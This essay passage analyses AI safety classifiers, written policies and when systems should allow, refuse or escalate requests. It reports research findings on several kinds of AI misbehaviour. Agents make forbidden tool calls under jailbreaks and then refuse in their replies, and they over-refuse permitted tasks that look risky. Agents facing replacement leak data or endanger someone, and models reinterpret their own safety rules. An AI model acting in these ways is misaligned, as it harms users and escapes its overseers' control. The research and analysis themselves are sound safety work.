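An assistant with tools gives its verdict both in its reply and in whether it acts. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP* that the two can conflict. They gave six models from early 2026 tools for handling sensitive data in six regulated fields, then requested data that the models should not touch, mostly using jailbreaks. Sometimes a model refused in its final reply after it had already called the forbidden tool. Even with a system prompt that warned against this, it happened 219 times, in about 5% of the interactions.

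When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 interactions in which its final reply was a refusal (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of interactions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, largely because it used no tools at all in 74% of its interactions. Among interactions with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

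Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the reply after the last tool call, so in some of the 219 cases the model may have looked up a record and then refused because of what it was. The look-up may itself breach privacy, but refusing after a look-up is different from refusing while carrying out the action.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) tested models in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, using the same prompts and rules with and without tools. Two models never broke the rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they could act. An assistant's refusals of text requests are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the corresponding actions.

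Agents can also fail by declining permitted work because it looks dangerous. Yang and colleagues built families of tasks from one workflow, varying separately how risky a task looked and whether it was permitted. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Inability probably explains little of this, since an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, against 37.1% for the original. But the uncensored version acted safely in only 66.4% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks, against 97.4% for the original.

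Classifiers trained on text transfer unevenly to actions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 77.3% on one set of agents' tool calls and zero on another. Its accuracy on the second set was about 71%, even though it caught none of the unsafe calls.

Zheng and colleagues trained their own classifier, StepGuard, on groups of synthetic examples. Each group contains an unsafe sequence of actions and two safe ones that match it up to the risky step. It also includes a harmless task that uses the same tools, to keep the classifier from treating a tool as dangerous in itself. StepGuard scored 93.0% on the set where Qwen3Guard scored zero, and 75.2% on the other.

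For the folder classifier, a similar group would include two examples of the same removal of eleven people, one where the user had asked for it and one where the user had asked only for a clean-up. These examples would teach the classifier to look for the user's permission, but they could not teach it to check who owns the folder unless its input included the owner.

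## Can a written policy settle the cases that examples leave open?

A written policy settles some of those cases, because it can apply to cases that nobody has labelled. Suppose the folder agent's classifier is given this rule: "Block any change to who can open a shared resource, unless the user asked for it." The rule covers the eleven colleagues, shared calendars and tools that nobody has built yet. It also contradicts h*, the rival rule that matched every label but allowed changes to shared folders, and so rules it out. Anthropic's auto mode relies on written rules of this kind. Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret the policy's words too, but disputes about real policies rarely involve readings as wild as quus. They usually arise when people who all understand a word meet a case that its past use doesn't decide.

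### Open texture in words and laws

Waismann's example of such a word is "cat". In a passage quoted by Shapiro and Roberts (2019) in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, he goes next door to check that there is a cat there, looks at it, strokes it and makes it purr. Suppose the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and past use of the word doesn't determine which. Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to a.

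Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and people can sharpen it by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. A policy writer can sharpen "mass email" in the same way by choosing a number of recipients. This works because the writer knows in advance where the doubt lies. With open texture nobody knows that, because we cannot envisage every situation in which someone might apply the word, as Margalit explains in *Open Texture*.

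The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates share only some of a car's features, so an official applying the rule to them must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". Hart thought lawmakers should not try to remove such choices with ever more detailed rules, because they would then be deciding some cases before anyone knew what was at stake in them.

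Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, thought that even the plain cases depend on more than a rule's words. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the ban on vehicles in the park was meant for it. According to Schauer (2008), *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller insisted that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome.

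Scholars disagree about whether Hart meant the same thing as Waismann by "open texture". Brian Bix traced the idea to Waismann and Wittgenstein in *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language* (1991), and later placed Hart's version half-way between a theory of meaning and a theory of how to interpret statutes. Hart wrote to Bix that he had meant a feature of any language with general classifying terms. Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023) reports both views and concludes that Hart was describing ordinary vagueness. The difference matters to anyone drafting a policy, because more drafting can remove doubts the drafter could foresee but not those that haven't occurred to the drafter. Bicycles are a foreseeable case, since people already rode them when Hart wrote and a careful drafter could have mentioned them.

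### The letters and "deceptive impersonation"

Suppose the assistant's developer adds a clause forbidding "deceptive impersonation". A woman then asks for six letters in her dead mother's voice to send to her younger brother.

Part of the doubt comes from missing facts. If the brother is thirty-four and asked for the letters himself, they deceive nobody. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not separating questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. The distinction matters here because a policy writer can't supply the brother's age, and even knowing it may not settle the case.

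Suppose someone writes letters in the voice of a nine-year-old boy's dead mother, and the boy will believe that she wrote them before she died. In the plain case of deceptive impersonation, a scammer poses as somebody's grandson, hiding who he is, using the identity of a living person who would object, and taking something from the target. Here the person impersonated is dead and might have approved, and the writer wants to comfort the boy. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often shows up when features that people assumed would go together occur separately. Their example, from Simon Blackburn, is the word "mother", which was clear enough until one woman could produce the ovum and another carry the child.

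On Hart's view, the letters fall outside the clear core of the clause, so whoever applies it has to choose. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He argued that a hard case can have a right answer, because judges must also apply the principles that best justify the settled law as a whole. He distinguished a concept, such as cruelty, from people's rival conceptions of it, and thought one conception could be better than another.

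A follower of Dworkin would therefore read the clause together with the developer's other rulings. The developer allowed ghostwritten wedding speeches and role-play as historical figures, and forbade posing as a relative to get money. These rulings fit the principle that nobody should be misled about who is speaking to them, which counts against the letters. They also fit the principle that nobody should use a false identity to take advantage of someone, which allows the letters. Dworkin would say that one of these principles justifies the policy better, and he may be right. *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982) argues against him that distinguishing concepts from conceptions cannot eliminate non-trivial discretion.

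The dispute affects whether a verdict on the letters can be correct, but it matters less to whether anyone can predict the verdict. Two careful reviewers who both accept Dworkin's theory could still prefer different principles, and two classifiers given the same clause could differ in the same way.

### How a classifier reads a policy

A policy-conditioned classifier receives the written policy along with each case, so a developer can change the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI released two in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It made them by further training the general reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

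Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how one software library runs the model. The library puts the developer's policy in the system message, the part of the input reserved for the operator's instructions, and adds a short instruction about the form of the answer. The model then receives the text to be judged, reasons about it in writing, and ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE, which the library converts into a verdict. If the policy contains the clause on impersonation, the model can work out from the text whether the letters fall under it, even if none of its training examples involved a dead parent.

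OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the models they were built from, with the much larger GPT-5 and with an internal classifier called Safety Reasoner. In the first test, each model was given several policies at once, and its answer for a text counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The other two tests used a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat.

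| Model | Right on every policy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% on several policies at once understates how often the model is right about each one. If there were five policies and the model's errors on them were independent, it would be right about each one 86% of the time. With ten policies, the figure would be 93%. Training on how to apply policies evidently helped, since both safeguard models scored more than 11 points higher on this test than the models they started from.

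The tests don't fully show how well gpt-oss-safeguard would apply a developer's new policy. All three used OpenAI's own policies or prompts adapted from them, and the report doesn't state how closely these resemble the policies used in training. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard does by reasoning from the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for, among other uses, risks where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier.

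The model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how it understood the policy. OpenAI cautions that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy. A developer who reads a sensible explanation of the verdict on the letters can't be sure that the same explanation would apply to the next case.

### Classifiers that ignore the policy

Supplying a policy doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses it. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested five harm classifiers that accept risk definitions in their prompts. They first used a widely adopted list of hazards similar to what the classifiers had trained on. Then they tested the classifiers on 2,333 prompts using eight categories of financial-services risk, such as failing to stay impartial about investments or disclosing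 confidential information. They ran the same tests on the general-purpose assistant each classifier was made from, or a close relative of that assistant.

| Classifier | F1, familiar policy | F1, finance policy | General model, familiar policy | General model, finance policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
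| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

In four of the five pairs, the general model applied the finance policy better than the specialist did. Safety training had taught the specialists a particular policy and made them worse at applying others.

A likely reason is that when every training example comes with the same policy, a classifier that ignores the policy fits the labels as well as one that uses it. Liu and colleagues produced this failure by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, on about 24,000 prompts labelled under one twelve-category policy. Its F1 for naming the violated categories was 0.80 on new prompts under that policy and 0.02 under the finance policy.

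Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training, adds a second copy of every example with an altered policy. There are two alterations:

- In category deletion, they remove between one and five categories at random and renumber the rest. A harmful prompt keeps at least one category that it violates, so it stays harmful, but the right category number may change.
- In guideline editing, a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) takes a harmless prompt and rewrites a category, or invents a new one, so that the prompt now violates the policy. For example, a question about whether people may eat any animal became a violation once the policy had a category on the ethical treatment of animals.

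Guideline editing gave 7,752 prompts opposite labels under two policies. A classifier that ignores the policy returns the same verdict both times, so it must be wrong on at least one copy of each prompt, which is at least 16% of the 48,192 training examples. A classifier can fit both labels only by using the policy text. The identical folder commands also had conflicting labels, but a classifier could not fit those because nothing in the input accounted for the difference, as the policy does here.

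| Training of Llama-3.2-1B | F1, familiar policy | F1, finance policy | F1 for naming the category, finance policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning with one fixed policy | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

The one-billion-parameter model matched Granite-Guardian-8B on the finance policy and beat Llama-Guard-3-8B. Extra data alone did not explain this, because duplicating the original examples gave an F1 of only 0.67.

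The results are weaker than they first appear. When Liu and colleagues used guideline editing without category deletion, the model flagged every prompt, which still gave an F1 of 0.67, higher than Llama-Guard-3-8B's 0.65. A model is less likely to name the right category by accident, and on that measure the small model scored only 0.39, against 0.53 for Llama-Guard-3-8B and 0.62 for ShieldGemma-9B. In a second model, Gemma-2-2B, the method did little more than undo the damage from ordinary safety fine-tuning. The model's F1 on the finance policy was 0.81 before any safety fine-tuning, 0.75 after the ordinary kind and 0.80 after Augmented Policy Training. The finance policy was also not completely new, because the researchers used 800 other prompts from the same collection to check their models during development.

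Accuracy also depended on how far a category was from the training policy. The 1B model missed 45% of the prompts that violated the rule on impartial financial services, compared with 7% for personal information, which the training policy also covers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the miss rate on the impartiality prompts was 92%.

Another weakness is that the researchers edited policies only to turn harmless prompts into violations, because making a harmful prompt acceptable can require changes to several categories. The model was therefore never trained on a policy change that made a forbidden request acceptable. That might matter for exceptions, such as a sentence allowing memorial letters when the family knows who wrote them. By contrast, a new prohibition on impersonation would be fairly similar to the training data, since about a tenth of the 4,788 invented categories concerned unauthorised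 role-playing or impersonation.

### When the written principles conflict

Developers also write guidance for their assistants, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents influence an assistant mainly through training, so it doesn't have to read them each time it answers. They are much broader than a list of harms, and their principles can conflict on the same request.

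Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such requests. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values. One asks for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. After generating versions in which the user clearly favours one side, they had more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings, using whichever of the two values divided the assistants more:

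$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(r_1^{v}, \ldots, r_{12}^{v}\right)$$

The assistants diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, but this could be because the companies have different policies and train their models differently, not because any document is at fault. A comparison among five OpenAI models is more informative. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Model Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. They judged all five models' answers noncompliant in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

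A written policy can leave cases open when its principles conflict. The Model Spec includes the principle "assume best intentions" and restrictions on dangerous information. For some research questions, answering could break the restrictions and refusing could break the principle.

The judges' own disagreements bear more directly on what words cover. Across 5,000 answers, two judges agreed 72% of the time on average. Since they flagged about 40% of the answers overall, unrelated verdicts would have agreed about 52% of the time, and the standard measure of agreement beyond chance is

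$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

One disagreement resembles the case of the letters. A user asked an OpenAI model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis to share with friends, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the Model Spec, citing the idea that the assistant should push back like a "conscientious employee". Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not, because the Spec lets users transform material they supply. Both judges had the full text, and both cited a relevant part of it.

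In another case, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one containing no false statements. o3 judged that this met the requirement of factual accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately leaving out established theories violated it. Adding a sentence on omissions to the policy would settle what "accurate" covers for curricula.

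Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements they discuss and attribute most of them to differences in interpretation rather than carelessness. They designed their scenarios to create conflicts, so the scenarios overstate how often such disagreements occur. The judges are models from three companies, and OpenAI could overrule them by publishing its own reading. But a ruling issued after a request arrives doesn't help someone who needed to predict the verdict beforehand.

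### Teaching the document before the examples

A written document can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many synthetic documents discussing its specification, after pretraining and before the usual fine-tuning on example conversations.

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or merely a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations.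 The first copy went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both rules fitted the examples, and the documents determined which rule each model adopted. The difference held across four training seeds.

They tested the method on a more serious problem, in which an agent working with a company's email learns that it may be replaced and could try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering someone. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, none involving such situations. The first row below shows results for fine-tuning without midtraining, on examples that include written reasoning about the specification.

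| Training | Harmful choices, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful choices, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Before this training, the rates were 68% and 54%. Midtraining's advantage over fine-tuning with reasoning disappeared for Qwen3-32B when Li and colleagues used much more fine-tuning data, because both methods then brought the rate close to zero. It's unclear whether midtraining would still help on harder tests.

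Evidence from larger models is mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The two differed on questions much like the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared on realistic chats and agent tasks, especially after reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because OpenAI's documents were stories about AI systems and didn't explain a specification, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training. A follow-up on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that fine-tuning on chats gave the model traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations.

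Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the document. The first had five bare rules, which left room for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The second explained the reasons for each rule, and the third, as long as the second, divided the rules into detailed subrules.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
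|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with their reasons | 2% | 0% |

The result bears on a difference between companies, since Li and colleagues associate OpenAI's Model Spec more with clear rules and Claude's constitution more with teaching judgement. Their experiment suggests that reasons help a model apply a rule as its writers intended, much as Fuller thought that a rule's purpose guides a judge. But in their scenarios it was clear which actions were wrong. Explaining the purpose of a ban on deceptive impersonation would help less with the letters if the policy's writers had never decided whether the ban was meant to protect people's beliefs or their interests.

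### Which rule, and what its words cover

Many rules fit the examples, and developers can use a written policy to tell people and models which one they had in mind. In the folder case, that is most of the missing information. One sentence about shared resources excludes h* and settles many unlabelled kinds of action at once, whereas each new labelled example settled only one.

The policy's own wording leaves some cases open. Suppose the agent changes no permissions but moves the files from the shared folder to the user's private one, so the eleven colleagues can no longer open them. This is a "change to who can open a shared resource" if the resource is the files, but not if it is the folder, and the developers may never have considered which they meant. They can add a ruling or replace the phrase with a more exact one. Shapiro and Roberts note that communities handle new cases in similar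 ways, such as deciding them, letting a word take on two senses or coining new terms, and that some open texture can remain afterwards.

The clause on impersonation helps less, because the developers' examples already ruled out the scams it plainly covers. To apply it to the letters, a reviewer has to decide whether they are deceptive, and people who agree on every fact could still disagree about that.

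A policy also fixes a verdict only if the classifier follows it, and the results on the finance policy show that it may not. Someone who knew the clause on shared resources could predict with some confidence that a classifier trained to read policies would flag the removal of the eleven colleagues, but she would have to guess which interpretation it would apply to the letters. Neither OpenAI nor Liu and colleagues report how often two training runs of the same policy-reading classifier lead to the same interpretation.

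## How should a model or classifier act when its verdict is not settled?

When a verdict is unsettled, a system should usually ask someone before it refuses or goes ahead, if asking is quick and the answer is reliable. When asking is slow or the answer is unreliable, the best choice depends on how likely harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. This choice is still necessary with a written policy, because the policy leaves some cases open and a classifier may not follow it. But a system can act on doubt only if its developer can detect it, and a deployed model returns one verdict with no sign of what another training run would have returned.

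### Confidence scores

A harm classifier's score near the threshold suggests doubt only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four harm classifiers on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, about half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. On harmless items, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence differed from its accuracy by 73 percentage points on average.

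A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T, which the developer fits on labelled cases:

$$s_T(x) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}\right)$$

This T is different from the temperature that controls how random an assistant's replies are. For Hu's six models, the best value of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A raw score of 0.01 becomes 0.15 when T is 2.7 and 0.38 when T is 9. The correction never moves a score across 0.5 or changes the order of the cases, so it changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5. But a system that asks a person whenever the probability of harm is above 5% would now ask about the case that scored 0.01, which it used to pass.

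The four harm classifiers were better calibrated than the general models and gave fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and a classifier can label a case harmless with high confidence because its policy doesn't cover that kind of harm.

Harm classifiers can also be confidently wrong about harmless requests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed prompts to several classifiers a little at a time and found that the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when an alarming phrase appeared. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% and a small version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%. To address this, they propose a classifier that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the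 whole text. Its average calibration error was 0.088, against 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, but it still flagged 12% of the PHTest prompts.

A model's confidence is useful for deciding which cases a person should review, but how useful depends on the model. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B.

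Even a well-calibrated score comes from a single training run, so a score of 0.02 doesn't show whether another run would have given the same case 0.55. Changing the prompt is one way to find some fragile verdicts without retraining. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of 12 tests.

### Inputs unlike the training data

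An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an input is. Some measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation, and others treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither distance nor confidence shows whether an input comes from a different distribution.

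In one experiment, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was shown pictures of dogs. A distance-based detector distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537, barely above chance, because the network's training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Detectors based on confidence also did badly. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, they accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 92% of the examples from a different task, QNLI.

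The classifier monitoring the folder agent could fail in the same way. Its training examples did not require it to distinguish changing people's access from renaming a folder, so it might represent the two actions alike and approve the access change with high confidence.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not identify unsettled verdicts. The request for letters in a dead mother's voice is unfamiliar, yet in the invented figures the model refuses it in 97 of 100 runs. The model may refuse a familiar request close to the boundary in half of its runs.

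Teaching a model to recognise unfamiliar cases can make it worse at handling variations on familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated pictures. It got better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10%. They also tried adding an "anything else" class. When its examples were cups and skyscrapers, the class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which resembled the porcupines among the ordinary classes. A developer who labels a few strange requests "ask a person" should therefore expect the label to extend only to similar requests.

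### Agreement between several models

An ensemble, a group of separately trained models that judge the same case, is the most direct way to estimate the flag share, and the developer can also average the models' scores. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares a group of doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis with a group who are each sure but disagree. Both groups produce the same average. Similarly, ten classifier scores of 0.5 have the same average as five scores of 0 and five of 1, but only the second set shows that the verdict depends on the training run.

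Ensembles fail when their members are too alike. Developers usually build several classifiers by fine-tuning one pretrained model, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that ensembles of large models often add little, partly because such copies tend to settle on similar solutions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that ensembles become less diverse as their members share more of their training before they branch. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two judge models trained from the same base with different seeds correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second seed added only about as much as a tenth of an independent judge.

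These results suggest that classifiers fine-tuned from one base can all agree on a case while a classifier built on another base returns the opposite verdict, in which case their agreement would overstate how settled the verdict is. Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their assistants' refusals correlated at 0.984 between assistants from the same pretraining run and at 0.811 between assistants from different runs on the same corpus. Suppose half of all pretraining runs lead to a classifier that flags the folder action, and that copies built on the same run always agree. Five copies from one run would then give a unanimous verdict, though the flag share is 0.5. If the developer instead built one classifier on each of five pretraining runs, all five would agree only one time in sixteen.

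Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, so their verdicts are not always independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge shared more errors in a fact-checking experiment than two Qwen judges of different sizes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different providers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

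Disagreement between models is also a poor guide to disagreement between people. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) concludes that a model must train on people's disagreements to predict them. Almost all the runs refuse the letters, so their verdicts don't reveal that people are divided about them.

The kind of uncertainty that matters depends on what the developer will do about it. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's expected error into the error that even the best possible predictor would make and the excess, called regret. Suppose six in ten reviewers would allow the letters. A classifier that refuses them disagrees with a randomly chosen reviewer 60% of the time, but the best possible classifier would still disagree 40% of the time, so the regret is 20%. If all reviewers would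 flag the folder action and 46% of runs pass it, the expected error is 46% and all of it is regret. A developer who wants the fewest disputed verdicts should send the letters to a person first, while one who wants to correct the model's own mistakes should start with the folder action.

### The cost of allowing, refusing and asking

Suppose that allowing a harmful case costs 10, refusing a harmless one costs 1, and asking a user or reviewer costs 0.5 and always gives the right answer. If the probability of harm is p, the expected costs are

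$$\text{allow} = 10p, \qquad \text{refuse} = 1-p, \qquad \text{ask} = 0.5$$

If p is the probability that a request is harmful, allowing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.05, refusing when p is above 0.5, and asking in between. Classifiers from three training runs score the same case 0.02, 0.03 and 0.55, so under these thresholds two would allow it and one would refuse.

| Harm probability | Allow | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
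|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Allow |
| Second run, 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Allow |
| Third run, 0.55 | 5.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| Mean, 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Ask |

Asking is not the best choice under any single run's probability, and a majority vote would allow the case, with an expected loss of 2.00. The mean is the right probability to use if the developer has no reason to trust one run more than another and the runs together are calibrated. Asking would still be better than allowing even if the third run deserved much less weight. If the other runs average 0.025, one dissenting run in twenty is enough to bring the mean above 0.05.

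The costs are a judgement about the kind of harm. The table below changes one cost at a time and gives the best choice at the mean of 0.20.

| Changed cost | Allow below | Refuse above | Choice at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.50 | Ask |
| Allowing harm costs 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Allow |
| Allowing harm costs 100 | 0.005 | 0.50 | Ask |
| Refusing a harmless case costs 4 | 0.05 | 0.875 | Ask |
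| Asking costs 0.95 | 0.091 | 0.091 | Refuse |

In the last row, asking carries such a high loss that it never minimizes expected loss, so the system should refuse when p is above 1/11.

Asking doesn't always give the right answer. If the person asked wrongly clears a share m of harmful cases and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones, the cost of asking becomes

$$\text{ask} = 0.5 + 10\,m\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

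If both error rates are 10%, asking at p = 0.20 has an expected loss of 0.78, barely less than refusing. If both are 15%, asking has an expected loss of 0.92, and refusing is better.

A clarifying question works well when the danger is a misunderstanding. The user who asked for a clean-up has no reason to lie about whether eleven colleagues should lose access, so one question would probably settle the matter. Asking works badly against malice. If everyone who means harm gives a false answer and the system believes it, the loss from asking is 0.5 higher than the loss from allowing the request. At p = 0.20, even if harmless users always answer convincingly, asking has a lower loss than refusing only if fewer than 15% of harmful cases get through.

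### The burden and reliability of human review

Human reviewers are sometimes wrong. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators of the same online community disagreed about 13% and 23% of comments. If two reviewers disagree 23% of the time and make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is wrong about 13% of the time. Escalating the case at p = 0.20 to one such reviewer would cost about 0.87, slightly more than refusing it. A majority of three would be wrong only about 5% of the time, but three reviewers would cost 1.5 before counting any mistakes.

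Koshy and colleagues built a system that predicts which cases will divide moderators and sends only those to a panel. On a large set of toxic comments, sending a third of the cases to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller set, where paid workers applied a real community's rule, the system had to send 60% of the cases to get a similar result.

Sending the wrong cases to reviewers can cost more than having no review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the moderation company Zefr, estimated in *LLM Performance Predictors* that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake. On a text dataset, accepting every verdict from GPT-4o-mini would have cost $127. Escalating cases by simple confidence measures cost $132 to $138, because too many of the escalated verdicts were already correct. A small model trained to predict GPT-4o-mini's mistakes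 cut the cost to $38 and escalated 16% of cases. But on a set of videos in 12 languages, using the same method with Qwen3-32B cost more than accepting every verdict. The estimates assume that reviewers catch every mistake sent to them.

At an escalation rate of 16%, a service with a million requests a day would need 160,000 reviews. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about 330 people. The researchers' test set contained an unusually large share of mistakes, so ordinary traffic might need fewer reviews. Still, few consumer services could review even 1% of requests promptly.

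Bachar and colleagues also let the model answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the definition is inconclusive. They would send cases with inconclusive evidence to a senior reviewer and use cases with an inconclusive definition to revise the policy. The folder action mostly lacks evidence, such as who owns the folder. The letters mostly expose a gap in the policy, and a reviewer who ruled on them without revising the policy would have to make the same choice again for the next family.

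### Refusing by default, complying by default and partial answers

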